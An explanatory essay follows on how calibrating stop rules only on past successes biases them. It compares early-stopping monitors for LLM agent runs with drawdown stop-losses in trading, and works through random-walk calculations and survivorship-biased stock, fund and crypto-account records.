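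The certificate requires many new successes when the recall target is high. If the cutoff stops none of n new successes, the highest recall that can be certified with 95 percent confidence is 0.05^(1/n). Certifying that the cutoff keeps 98 percent of successes therefore takes at least 149 new successes, and 99 percent takes at least 299. By the same calculation, a fresh sample of 90 successes, the number in StopLoss's GPT calibration set, could certify a 5 percent false-stop limit only if the cutoff stopped none of them.

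Ruan and colleagues tested three small models on a text-based crafting game and a simulated shop, with 800 runs for each combination. They saved 24.7 to 60.2 percent of the generated text at 90 percent recall, and 13.6 to 45.0 percent at 95 percent recall. Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its target, but these tests used the same kinds of task as the calibration. They write that the probes, the cutoffs and the overall control all need new labelled data when conditions change. Without this step, StopLoss's false-stop rate jumped on Pro.

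In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on successful and failed runs, then set its cutoff from successful runs, with a false-alarm target of 10 percent. Its recall, the share of failures it caught, ranged from 56.1 to 93.0 percent, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also measured how early the warnings came. Two simpler methods caught at least 81 percent of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but only just before the runs ended, when stopping them would have saved little.

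In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use failed runs as well as successful ones to choose the cutoff. They search for the stopping rule that catches the most failures while stopping no more than a chosen share of successes. With a 5 percent target, this saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of the text processed by four agents. On the agent with the 20.4 percent saving, they also tested an adapted version of the method from *AgentStop* (Pham, Katevas and colleagues, 2026), which uses signals such as word probabilities and repeated steps, and it saved 12.5 percent.

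| Method | What the target limits | Failures train the score | Failures help set the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Successes stopped | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Successes stopped | Yes | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | Successes stopped at any check | Yes | Only in dividing the limit among checks |
| Wang and colleagues | Successes stopped | Yes | Yes |

Work on robots includes both approaches. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a time-varying cutoff set from successful runs, with a guarantee that covers only false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also describes a procedure that limits both false alarms and failures missed or caught too late. Calibrating the second limit requires failed runs.

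At the other extreme, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) fits monitors to healthy runs, without failure labels. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested the released monitor on 67,074 coding runs. For the first thirty steps, the monitor's AUC was between 0.44 and 0.55, close to chance. This was a new setting for the monitor, so such monitors may still work in the settings where their designers fitted them.

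### Hard tasks and failing runs

Even when the failures are kept, a monitor can score well by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, without detecting which attempts at a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens during an attempt and scores it by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts. Within either task, its AUC is exactly 0.5, because all ten attempts receive the same score.

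They found the same pattern in large collections of repeated attempts. Among runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In one simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Probes on internal activations were also close to chance early on, which suggests that some of the early signal in Ruan and colleagues' work may reflect task difficulty. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different models and tasks.

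Liang and colleagues have one test run per task for each agent, so their results cannot separate the two explanations either. The distinction matters even to someone who simply abandons stopped runs. Stopping an attempt at a hopeless task saves money either way, but if the monitor only detects hard tasks, a filter applied before the run starts would save more.

The distinction matters most to someone who wants to stop a run and try again. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs and found an AUC of about 0.50 within tasks after 20,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process). They then used the recorded runs to compare restarting with continuing the first attempt under the same total budget. Continuing solved more tasks and used less of the budget on average in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and cutoff, partly because a restart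 discards work already done.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping this work can help. With a false-stop target of 25 percent and a fresh budget for each restart, restarting from scratch raised one agent's success rate from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. Offering the new attempt the stopped run's code edits raised it to 71.8 percent. Their monitor also cannot stop a run until after 20 steps. This fits Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' finding that, at least for weaker agents, successful and failing attempts at the same task become easier to tell apart as they go on.

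## How survivors distort the meaning of a drawdown

An investor deciding when to give up on a falling investment has much the same problem as the construction committee. The score is usually a drawdown, the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall in a record. An investment that rises from 100 to 150, drops to 75 and then climbs to 200 has a maximum drawdown of 50 percent, although it was never more than 25 percent below its starting value. Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020) report in *Drawdowns* that asset managers routinely use drawdowns to decide which funds to put money into and when to take it out.

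A cutoff can be set at a level that past drawdowns rarely exceeded. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2016) define a drawdown threshold this way in *Drawdown*. Their 90 percent threshold is the level that one maximum drawdown in ten exceeds, and they calculate it for six-month periods of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1950 and 2013. The length of the period matters because a longer one leaves more time for a deep fall. A cutoff taken from successful three-month trades would therefore close too many good positions held for a year.

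Other investors calculate the cutoff from a model of a healthy strategy. The model usually takes as input the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of its returns. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) tabulates, for a range of Sharpe ratios and periods, the median drawdown and a "worry line" that one in ten such strategies would cross. When a strategy crosses this line, its manager should lower the assumed Sharpe ratio or cut the strategy. If the model is right, the line has a false-stop rate of 10 percent, but its failure capture is unknown.

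*You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017) works out how the depth and length of the latest drawdown should change the estimated Sharpe ratio. It also warns that managers and investors tend to underestimate how deep and long the drawdowns of a sound strategy can be. Van Hemert and colleagues find that drawdown rules can be particularly useful for detecting managers who have lost the ability to outperform, for example because key staff left or the fund grew too large.

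### Winners and losers in Sweeney's method

John Sweeney, a trader and magazine editor, developed a way to set stops from a trader's own past trades. A stop, or stop-loss, is a price at which the trader sells to limit the loss. Sweeney first described the method in *Technical Analysis of Stocks & Commodities* in October 1985. When a reader asked for a concrete example, he applied the method to US Treasury bonds in *Using Maximum Adverse Excursions for stops*.

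The maximum adverse excursion is the furthest the price moves against the trader between entry and exit. If someone buys at 100, the price falls to a low of 94, and they sell at 110, the excursion is 6. Unlike a drawdown, it is measured from the entry price, so a fall from a later peak counts only if the price drops below the entry price.

In *Quantifying The Tried And True*, Sweeney measures how far both good and bad trades move against the trader, and argues that the size of this move, or excursion, helps to tell them apart. According to *Sweeney, Campaign Trading* (2010), a review of one of his books by Reading the Markets, the trader runs the trading rules on past prices, divides the trades into winners and losers, and tabulates the excursions of each group. With decent rules, the winners should have clearly smaller excursions. The trader then chooses a stop that gives an acceptable combination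 of profit and loss. In *Maximum Excursion*, Dobrovolsky (2002) describes a plot of each trade's final profit or loss against its largest unrealised loss, which also includes both winners and losers.

Some trading advice measures how far trades fell but includes only the winners. O'Reilly's *What Is Hold Time Loss?*, an extract from the manual *Trading Basics*, examines all of its author's winning trades except those opened and closed on the same day. Of those lasting less than a month, 57 percent never fell more than 5 percent below the purchase price, and 87 percent never fell more than 10 percent. A 10 percent stop would therefore have ended about 13 percent of these winning trades. This answers the author's question of how far away to place a stop so as to remain in winning trades. But if 87 percent of his losing trades also stayed within 10 percent, a trade that hit the stop would be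 no more likely to lose than one that didn't.

The 7 Circles' *Van Tharp 7* summarises similar advice from a book by the trading coach Van Tharp. One of his suggestions is to find the maximum adverse excursion of all winning trades and set the stop at some ratio of it. Tharp does compare winners with losers and finds that good trades seldom go far against the trader. He also warns that this after-the-fact analysis risks fitting the stop to accidents of past data.

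### A fair walk from 100 to 0 or 200

The consequences can be calculated exactly for a simple game in which an investment starts at 100 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step. It succeeds if it reaches 200 and fails if it reaches 0. For simplicity, the fall is measured from the starting stake, as in Sweeney's method, rather than from the latest peak.

Because the game is fair, the average final value of a walk now at x is x. If the walk reaches 200 with probability p and otherwise ends at 0, then 200p = x, so p = x/200. Half of all walks that start at 100 succeed, but only a quarter of those that reach 50 do. By the same reasoning, a walk at x reaches an upper level H before a lower level L with probability (x − L)/(H − L).

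To fall to a level a and still succeed, a walk must first go from 100 to a without touching 200, which has probability 100/(200 − a). It must then climb from a to 200 without touching 0, which has probability a/200. Multiplying these gives the share of all walks that do both, and dividing by one half gives the share of successes:

share of successes that ever fell to a = [100/(200 − a) × a/200] / (1/2) = a/(200 − a)

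At a = 50 this is one third. Of 1,000 walks, 500 succeed, about 167 of them after losing half the stake. In total, about 667 walks fall to 50, and 500 of those go on to fail. An investor who has just lost half therefore has little reason to be reassured that a third of successful investments once did too.

If the investor applies the 5 percent rule to these successes, the cutoff is the level at which a/(200 − a) = 0.05, or about 9.5. (A walk with steps of 1 can only land on whole numbers, but the same formula holds for smaller steps.) The false-stop rate is 5 percent, as intended. Failure capture is 100 percent because every walk must pass 9.5 to reach 0. Of the stopped walks, 95 percent would have failed.

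This cutoff is nevertheless worthless, because it acts only after 90 percent of the stake has gone. Of 1,000 walks, it stops the 500 failures and saves about 9.5 on each, or 4,762 in total. It also stops 25 walks that would have succeeded and gained another 190.5 each, which loses the same 4,762. No other stop does better on average in a fair walk, because the expected final value from any level equals that level. High failure capture is useful only if the warning comes early enough to save something, and the agent monitors that caught failures just before the runs ended also warned too late.

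### A stop fitted to both outcomes

Zambelli (2016), in *Determining Optimal Stop-Loss Thresholds via Bayesian Analysis of Drawdown Distributions*, fits the cutoff to losing trades as well as winning ones. His example strategy buys when the hourly price is above its average over the past 20 hours and sells when it falls below. He runs the strategy without a stop and records each trade's maximum drawdown and return. He then groups the trades into bins by drawdown, multiplies the average return in each bin by the share of trades in it, and adds up the results from the smallest drawdown to the largest. The stop T is the upper edge of the bin at which this running total is highest:

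T = upper edge of the bin k that maximises Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ E(r | D in bin i) × P(D in bin i)

Here r is a trade's return and D is its maximum drawdown. The calibration is therefore not limited to successful trades, and no earlier stop has cut short the trades in the data.

Zambelli compares a live position with past trades whose maximum drawdown was in the same bin, but the live position may fall further. In the fair walk, only a quarter of the walks that reach 50 succeed, yet every finished walk whose lowest point was exactly 50 was a success, because all the failures went on to 0.

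The running total also omits trades that fall beyond the stop, although stopping them can lock in a loss. If the running total were applied to falls from the starting stake in the fair walk, it would be highest with a stop just above 0. It would include the gain of 100 on the half of the walks that succeed and omit the other half, which lose nearly everything. The average profit would appear to be 50, when it is actually zero.

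Zambelli tested the method on 114 stocks and funds between October 2014 and July 2016. It did better than the same strategy without a stop on 59 of them. The average gain in those cases was 7.16 percent, but the average loss in the others was 8.20 percent, so overall the stop cost slightly more than it saved. He thought there were too few trades to fit the stop well, so he made a second version that treated every hour with a buy signal as an artificial 20-hour trade. This version did better than no stop on 65 of the 114 and improved results by an average of 0.65 percent across all of them.

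Zambelli calls the evidence for the method's merit "undeniable", which is too strong, because he designed the second version after seeing the first one's results on the same assets and dates. A fair coin tossed 114 times would also give at least 65 heads about 8 percent of the time, and stocks tend to move together, so the 114 results are weaker evidence than 114 separate tosses. He himself cites Kaminski and Lo, who concluded in 2007 that whether stops help depends on the market regime. If prices behave like the fair walk, no stop can raise the average return, even one calibrated on complete records of winners and losers.

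### When an earlier stop shaped the records

Many traders have records only from a period when they were already using a stop. The trading site NexusFi points out that the losing trades in these records moved against the trader only as far as the old stop, and recommends collecting at least 200 trades with a wider stop than usual. In one of its examples, a trade that gained 7 ticks (the smallest price steps) had first gone 10 ticks against the trader. A 9-tick stop would have turned it into a loss, and the records would not have shown the gain.

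Suppose that a firm closes every walk that reaches 50. The successes in its records are the walks that reach 200 without touching 50, which are a third of all walks. For a level a between 50 and 100, the share of these successes that fell to a is

[100/(200 − a) × (a − 50)/150] / (1/3) = 2(a − 50)/(200 − a)

This equals 5 percent at about 53.7, which becomes the new cutoff. The same rule gave a cutoff of 9.5 when all the walks ran to the end. The investment has not changed, and the new cutoff mostly reproduces the firm's old decision to close at 50. The table gives the results for other closing rules.

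| Level at which the firm closed walks | Cutoff from the 5 percent rule | Share of all would-be successes stopped | Chance of success at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 26.9 | 16% | 13% |
| 50 | 53.7 | 37% | 27% |
| 80 | 81.2 | 68% | 41% |

Comparing winners with losers does not solve this problem if the firm counts every closed walk as a loser. Its records of 1,000 walks would then contain 333 winners that never fell to 50 and 667 losers that all did. A fall to 50 would seem to separate the two groups perfectly, although 167 of the 667 would have succeeded if the firm had left them open. The construction committee made the same mistake when it recorded every stopped project as a failure.

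The investor may not have chosen the old stop. Goldberg and Mahmoud describe investors who have borrowed money and, after a large drawdown, must sell near the bottom of the market because they cannot get more funding. They miss the recovery, so their records would show a loss even where the investment later succeeded.

Selection can therefore make a cutoff too loose or too tight. Suppose an investor wants to leave once the chance of success falls below one in four, which happens at 50. A cutoff of 9.5, taken from a complete set of successes, is far too loose. If the records come from a firm that closed walks at 80, the cutoff of 81.2 is much too tight, because the investor would abandon investments that still have a 41 percent chance of success.

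A biased choice of successes can also loosen the cutoff. If the investor studies only famous recoveries, say successes that had once fallen to 50 or below, the 5 percent rule gives a cutoff of 3.3, which would stop only 1.7 percent of all successes. Adding a safety margin doesn't reliably fix this, because the investor can't tell which way to move the cutoff without knowing how cases entered and left the records.

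### The upward drift of survivors

Selecting successful walks also changes how they appear to move from one step to the next. Each step of the original game is a fair coin toss. Among walks at x that will eventually succeed, however, the probability that the next step is upwards is

1/2 × [(x + 1)/200] / [x/200] = (x + 1)/(2x)

Among the successful walks, the chance that the next step is upward is 50.5 percent at a value of 100, 55 percent at 10, and 100 percent at 1, where a downward step would end the walk. The average step from a value of x is 1/x, so the successes appear to have an upward drift that is strongest close to failure. Someone who studied only these walks might conclude that investments tend to bounce back when they are nearly worthless.

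*Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (2022) derives the same drift for a continuous random path that never hits a barrier. In suitable units, the drift points away from the barrier and equals 1 divided by the distance to it. This holds even if the original path had a constant drift towards the barrier, so in this model the survivors of a process that normally leads to ruin have the same drift as the survivors of a fair one.

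There is an exact version of this result for the walk. Suppose one investment goes up with probability 51 percent at each step and another with probability 49 percent. Every successful path has exactly 100 more upward steps than downward ones. If p is the probability of going up, a successful path with d downward steps has probability

p¹⁰⁰ × [p(1 − p)]ᵈ

Swapping p and 1 − p changes only the first factor, which is the same for every successful path. The successful paths of the two investments therefore have the same distribution, even though 98.2 percent of walks succeed in one case and 1.8 percent in the other.

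The 5 percent rule gives a cutoff of about 33 for both investments, and every failure crosses it. But 73 percent of the walks that reach 33 recover if the chance of an upward step is 51 percent, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 recover if it is 49 percent. The investor cannot tell from the records of the successes which investment they came from, even if the records contain every price.

Studies of financial returns often include only securities that survived long enough to enter the data. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) found that this kind of selection creates a spurious relationship between risk and return. This can happen because, for a continuous path with volatility σ at a distance x from the barrier, the added drift is σ²/x, so doubling the volatility quadruples the added drift. Riskier survivors thus appear to earn more, even if risk had no reward across all the original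 investments.

Brown and colleagues also found that a surviving market's average return is higher near the beginning of its record than near the end. This fits the formula too, since survivors usually move away from the barrier, which weakens the added drift. The pattern may cause statistical tests to wrongly reject the hypothesis that prices follow a random walk. Brown and colleagues give a similar explanation for the rise in share prices before stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several. Studies of splits tend to leave out companies whose price is below its earlier average when they announce the split, and this selection alone is enough to produce the upward trend.

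Researchers disagree about the size of the effect for national stock markets. Brown and colleagues link survival to the equity premium puzzle, the difficulty of explaining why American shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Li and Xu (2002) reply in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* that a large bias would require an unrealistically high probability of market failure.

A rough calculation suggests that survivorship bias adds little to the measured returns of national markets. If 10 percent of markets lost everything over a century, the average final wealth in the survivors would be 1/0.9 times the average over all markets, which adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Adding 3 points a year would require about 95 percent of markets to fail. Individual companies and funds fail much more often than national markets do, so the bias in their records can be larger.

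## Drawdown records of stocks and funds with and without the failures

Much of the published evidence on how far a good investment can fall comes from lists of winners. The most widely quoted figures come from *Extreme Stock Market Performers*, a series of papers that Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, published in July 2020. Demasi (2022) explains in *Drawdowns: Even 'God's portfolio' can't avoid them* that, for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, Bessembinder took the 100 American stocks that had created the most wealth for their shareholders and measured the largest drawdown of each.

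In their best decade, the best-performing stocks had an average drawdown of 32.5 percent, lasting 10 months on average. In the decade before, the average was 51.6 percent over 22 months, according to a passage quoted in RIA Intel's interview with Bessembinder, *Essential Wisdom From America's Best-Performing Stocks*. The longest drawdown lasted three years in the best decade and eight years in the one before, according to The 7 Circles' *Bessembinder 6*.

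The two averages probably differ partly because of how he chose the stocks. A stock that loses 90 percent of its value must rise tenfold to regain its old peak, so few stocks that fall that far can end the same decade among its 100 best. In the previous decade, the eventual top 100 only had to survive, and a low price at the end of it left more room for later gains. Klement, in *Finding the Next Amazon*, reports Bessembinder's related finding that future top performers have often just come through a difficult period with many drawdowns.

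Bessembinder told RIA Intel that many investors would be tempted to sell during a fall of 50 or 70 percent, and that knowing how common such falls are among great investments may help them hold on. He also said that future winners are very hard to identify from what is observable today. In *Behaviors and Characteristics of Top Stocks*, LeCompte reports that over 98 percent of next-decade performance remained unexplained.

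Commentators have drawn stronger advice from the same figures. Demasi, a portfolio manager, tells investors to keep holding winning businesses. Novel Investor's *Enduring Drawdowns in Wonderful Companies* calls drawdowns buying opportunities for patient investors who have identified great companies in advance. Such investors would have little need for a cutoff, and the piece adds that a company's greatness is not always obvious at the time.

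The full distribution of winners' drawdowns, not just the average, is needed to calculate how many winners a given stop-loss would have sold. Estimating whether a stock that has halved is likely to be a winner also requires data on how many non-winners fell as far.

### Falls in a portfolio with perfect foresight

In Alpha Architect's *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor*, Wesley Gray tested how an investor who knew the future would have fared. Every five years from 1927 to 2016, he ranked the 500 largest American companies by their returns over the next five years and built a hypothetical portfolio from the top tenth. It gained nearly 29 percent a year, yet it lost 76 percent between August 1929 and May 1932. When Gray also bet against the tenth with the worst future returns, the largest drawdown was still 47 percent.

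Gray concluded that clients would probably have fired even a perfect manager during the bad years. His 76 percent drawdown is a poor guide to a cutoff for a single stock or fund, because it describes a whole portfolio during the Great Depression, when the stock market fell by 85 percent according to Demasi. It also spans two sets of winners, because Gray replaced the stocks at the start of 1932.

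The size of the deepest fall depends heavily on the period. BloombergQuint's *The Perfect Bull Market Portfolio Might Have Blown Up Your Firm* describes a repeat of the experiment on the bull market of the 2010s, in which the perfect portfolio fell by just over 22 percent at worst. An investor who set a stop-loss at the perfect portfolio's deepest fall would therefore choose 76 percent based on the original experiment and about 22 percent based on the 2010s.

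Gray's losing stocks cannot substitute for the missing failures either, because he left out every company without a full 60 months of returns, including any that went bankrupt in that period.

### Stocks that kept trading

Drawdowns look worse in samples that include disappointing stocks. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025), in *Drawdowns and Recoveries*, calculated the maximum drawdown of more than 6,500 American stocks between 1985 and 2024. The median was 85 percent, and the median time from peak to low was two and a half years. About 54 percent of the stocks never got back to their old peak. Stocks that fell further were less likely to recover, as these rows from the results show.

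| Maximum drawdown | Number of stocks | Share that regained the old peak |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 455 | 80% |
| 50–55% | 241 | 77% |
| 75–80% | 501 | 54% |
| 90–95% | 830 | 37% |
| 95–100% | 1,842 | 16% |

"Never" here can only mean that a stock had not recovered by the end of the data. Many of the drawdowns began in 2021, and some of those stocks may still recover.

Mauboussin and Callahan state a more serious limit at the outset. They wanted to study what happens after a stock's low, so they kept only companies that continued to trade. This excluded companies that an exchange had delisted (removed from trading) for cause or because of bankruptcy, whose stocks typically lose all their value.

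Even in this sample, the depth of a stock's fall is a weak guide to the company's quality. The six American companies that created the most wealth between 1926 and 2024, among them Apple, Amazon and ExxonMobil, had an average maximum drawdown of 80.3 percent, close to the 81 percent average for the whole sample. The difference was clearer among stocks that traded throughout the forty years, where the 20 with the highest returns had a median maximum drawdown of 72 percent and the 20 with the lowest had one of 96 percent. The low-return stocks also took longer to reach their lows, with a median of 8.2 years against 2.9. But these are the two extremes of a group that survived all forty years, so they provide little evidence about companies that went under.

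The 77 percent recovery rate in the second row is not the chance of recovery for a stock that is currently down 52 percent. That row contains only stocks that fell no further than 55 percent, and nobody can know yet whether this stock will be one of them. Zambelli's stop-loss method has the same flaw because it compares live trades with finished ones. A better comparison group is every stock whose deepest fall was at least 50 percent. Across all the published groups, about 2,598 of those 6,127 stocks, or 42 percent, recovered.

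Hindsight also explains much of the rebound after a low. The median stock in the group with the deepest drawdowns returned 295 percent in the year after its low, against 47 percent for stocks that had fallen by less than half. Prices are necessarily higher after the lowest point, and Mauboussin and Callahan call it unrealistic to assume that an investor could buy there. Leaving out companies that went to zero makes the rebound look even larger, just as the successful walks in the previous section appeared to bounce back most strongly when they were close to ruin.

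### Putting the delisted stocks back

The effect of the missing companies can be calculated for any assumed number of them. In the deepest group, 16 percent of 1,842 stocks recovered, which is about 295. If K delisted stocks belong in that group and none of them recovered, the true recovery rate is

295 / (1,842 + K)

Adding 500 missing stocks lowers the rate from 16 to 12.6 percent. Adding 1,000 lowers it to 10.4 percent, and adding 1,842, which doubles the group, lowers it to 8 percent.

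All the other rows of the published results stay the same, because a stock that loses everything belongs in the deepest group. An investor with a stop at 50 percent is still affected, because each such stock fell by 50 percent on its way to zero.

The next table shows what would have happened to someone who bought every stock at the peak before its deepest fall. A success is a stock that later returned to that price. The counts are approximate because they come from the published groups, and the figure of 1,842 missing stocks is only an illustration.

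| Stop at a loss of | Successes stopped | Failures stopped, none missing | Failures stopped, 1,842 missing | Chance of recovery if stopped, none missing | Chance of recovery if stopped, 1,842 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 98% | 42% | 33% |
| 75% | 49% | 83% | 88% | 33% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 57% | 72% | 23% | 13% |
| 95% | 10% | 43% | 62% | 16% | 8% |

The number of missing failures affects every figure except the share of successes stopped, though the effect is small where the stop already catches nearly all failures. Even a stop at a 95 percent drawdown would sell a tenth of the stocks that eventually recovered, so the 5 percent rule would set a deeper cutoff. In the fair walk of the previous section, the same rule set the cutoff at a loss of about 90 percent of the stake.

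The real value of K has to come from a list of delistings and their causes. The list should exclude takeovers, because an acquired company has not necessarily failed, and use the same minimum company size as the original sample. The abstract of an earlier study by Bessembinder, which Alpha Architect reproduces, gives −100 percent as the most common lifetime return of an American stock. The most common return can still apply to only a small share of stocks, so this does not determine K.

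The spreadsheet that accompanies the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* is a possible starting point. It has results for every common stock on the main American exchanges since 1926, but someone would still have to find out why each stock stopped trading.

Regaining the old peak is also a strict test of whether an investor was right to hold on. The median stock in the deepest group climbed back to 16 percent of its peak, but for a stock that had fallen by 97.5 percent, that is more than six times its low. Choosing a stop-loss therefore requires knowing the size of the later gains and losses as well as the number of recoveries.

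### An index with its former members restored

Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, tried to measure the effect of missing companies directly, using the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller Indian companies. People who test a trading strategy on such an index often use its current members for the whole period because the exchange does not publish past membership lists. Ranse reconstructed the membership for each quarter from 2016 to 2025 using daily trading files, which include companies that later disappeared. This gave 1,437 stocks that had belonged to the index at some time, of which 252 were current members.

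With equal amounts in each stock, the current members returned 26.2 percent a year and the full set of 1,437 stocks returned 21.2 percent. The maximum drawdown was 42.3 percent for the current members and 48.7 percent for the full set.

An investor who saw only the current members might decide that a healthy portfolio of small companies never falls by 45 percent, and sell at that point. The full portfolio did fall that far, and it still returned 470 percent over the nine years. In this case, leaving out the dropped companies made the cutoff too tight. These drawdowns are for two portfolios, so they do not show how far individual failures fell.

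Failed companies account for only some of the difference. Ranse classed 232 of the 1,437 stocks as delisted. Another 953 still traded but had left the index because they had grown too large or had shrunk. When Ranse weighted stocks by size, the full set beat the current members by 2 percentage points a year. The list of current members omits not only the failures but also the most successful small companies, which have moved up to an index of larger companies.

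The exact figures may be unreliable. Ranse ranked companies by daily trading value as a substitute for market value, and reports that this identified all 252 current members. But the rule selects ranks 151 to 400, which is only 250 stocks, so it could not have matched all 252 without some further adjustment. The average return of −7.7 percent for delisted stocks comes from ten of the 232, and four of those ten had gained. A company that changed its trading symbol could also look delisted, because Ranse tracked symbols rather than companies.

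The main calculation ends a delisted stock's record at its last recorded price. Assuming instead that shareholders then lost everything raises the gap in annual returns from 4.9 to 6.5 percentage points.

### Funds that stop reporting

Drawdown records omit failed funds when a researcher includes only funds that lasted. AQR's *Portfolio Risk and Performance* compares the returns and worst drawdowns of 102 funds, most of which use options to reduce risk or earn income, with those of simple mixtures of shares and cash. It includes only funds with returns for the whole period from January 2020 to April 2025, so a fund that closed after the market crash of March 2020 would be missing, even if its fall was the deepest. If the closed funds did worse than the others, the comparison makes this kind of fund look better than it was.

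Private funds such as hedge funds can also leave their worst months out of a database, because their managers generally choose whether to report returns. Suppose a fund rises from 100 to 120 and then falls to 84. Its manager stops reporting, and the fund eventually pays its investors 48. The database records a maximum drawdown of 30 percent, but the investors suffered one of 60 percent.

If a fund's record in the database ends before its drawdown passes 35 percent, and a researcher later learns that the fund failed, a test of a 35 percent cutoff on the database would count the fund as a failure that the cutoff missed, even though the fund's actual drawdown passed 35 percent. Missing months can therefore make a cutoff look worse at catching failures than it is. Funds that are missing entirely leave failures of every kind out of the test.

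Managers can also start reporting late. A firm might run several small funds privately and send a database the history of only the one that did well. That history then includes months before the fund began reporting, and if the fund had failed in those months, the database would never have recorded it.

A fund that stops reporting its returns may have succeeded rather than collapsed. Managers report mainly to attract investors, and a successful manager who already has all the money they can use has little reason to continue. To find out which happened, researchers need returns from a source that does not depend on the manager's choice to report, such as the accounts of the fund's investors.

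### Trading accounts on a public ledger

Traders on some cryptocurrency exchanges cannot stop reporting, because the exchange records their transactions publicly. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (Peng, 2026) uses such records from Hyperliquid, an exchange for contracts on future prices. In copy trading, followers automatically repeat the trades of another account, so their accounts collapse if that one does. Peng examined whether changes in a trader's behaviour give followers an early warning.

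Peng started from the 37,895 accounts on the exchange's public leaderboard and kept the 10,395 that had held at least $25,000 at some point before June 2025. The minimum applied to an account's earlier peak, not its current balance, so accounts that later collapsed stayed in the sample. Peng followed the whole sample until the end of April 2026.

The study defined a blow-up as a fall of more than 70 percent from an account's peak, with no recovery to 80 percent of that peak within 30 days. Trading losses also had to explain at least half of the fall. This condition was essential because 65 percent of the apparent collapses were traders withdrawing their money. An earlier version counted withdrawals as failures and reported a useful detector, but that result disappeared after the correction. Including every account is therefore not enough if the record mislabels how they ended.

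After setting aside three days on which many accounts collapsed together, Peng counted 2,621 blow-ups, about a quarter of the accounts.

Changes in behaviour seldom gave warning of these collapses. Of 2,477 accounts that blew up, 69 percent showed no gradual change in behaviour beforehand, and only 9 percent showed one before the balance had fallen by 10 percent. In nearly all of that 9 percent, the change was rising leverage, the use of borrowed money to enlarge a position.

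Peng next built a detector from three kinds of behaviour and fixed its settings on one set of accounts, then tested it against three simpler rules on a separate set of 990 blow-ups and 404 stable accounts. An alarm counted as early only if the balance was still at least 70 percent of its peak and the exchange had not yet forced the trader to sell. The last column below is the second share divided by the first, which is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a blow-up.

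| Warning sign | Stable accounts with a false alarm | Blow-ups caught early | Effect on the odds of a blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part behaviour detector | 4.0% | 2.1% | × 0.5 |
| Unusually high leverage | 7.4% | 10.5% | × 1.4 |
| Accelerating drawdown | 22.5% | 22.7% | × 1.0 |
| Rising leverage while adding to a losing position | 17.1% | 15.3% | × 0.9 |

The behaviour detector looks like the best of the four when tested only on stable accounts, where its false-alarm rate is just 4 percent, but it is the worst once the blow-ups are included. If a quarter of all accounts blow up, only about 15 percent of the accounts it flags would blow up, compared with about 32 percent of those flagged for high leverage. The detector's underlying score had an AUC of 0.49, so it ranked failing and stable accounts no better than chance.

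Peng instead recommends a plain stop based on the size of the drawdown, because it responds directly to losses. This advice is reasonable, but the study does not test it fully. A blow-up is by definition a fall of more than 70 percent, so every blow-up would trigger a stop set at a smaller loss. Peng does not report the important number, which is how many stable accounts such a stop would also close. Many of the collapses were also sudden. If a single oversized trade takes an account from a 5 percent loss to a 75 percent loss, a stop at 30 percent may act only after most of the money has gone.

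Even this record has gaps. The exchange supplies only about the last 10,000 transactions for each account, and Peng could not retrieve the full trading history of 139 of the 2,621 accounts that blew up. The results also cover only one exchange over eleven months.

### Drawdown rules tested on exchange-traded funds

Samir Varma, who runs an investment firm, tested drawdown stops on nearly three decades of data from dozens of exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains* summarises the results, which Varma published in the *Journal of Portfolio Management* in November 2025. Stops at a fixed drawdown rarely helped. Typically, an investor sold after a 10 percent fall, missed the recovery, bought again and then sold at another loss. Several of these small losses could add up to more than the one large loss the rule was meant to prevent.

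Stops at first appeared to work better for pairs trades, in which the investor bets on one fund and against another. Varma found that they were mostly limiting losses on pairs that had no good reason to be open at the time. Most of the benefit disappeared when he examined only the periods in which the reasoning behind each pair applied, but he chose those periods with hindsight. An investor who keeps a trade after the reason for it has gone may still benefit from a stop.

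Varma's summary does not mention whether the sample includes ETFs that have closed. A closed fund may have fallen and never recovered, which is the case where a stop helps most. Suppose several funds fall from 100 to 80, after which some return to 100 and the others sink to 20 and close. A stop at 80 leaves the investor with 80 every time. In a test on only the surviving funds, holding on always gives 100, so the stop appears to cost 20.

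If 30 of the 100 funds closed, though, holding on gave an average of only 76, which is 4 less than selling at the stop. The two choices gave the same average if 25 funds closed. The test on surviving funds shows the stop costing 20 whether 5 funds closed or 50.

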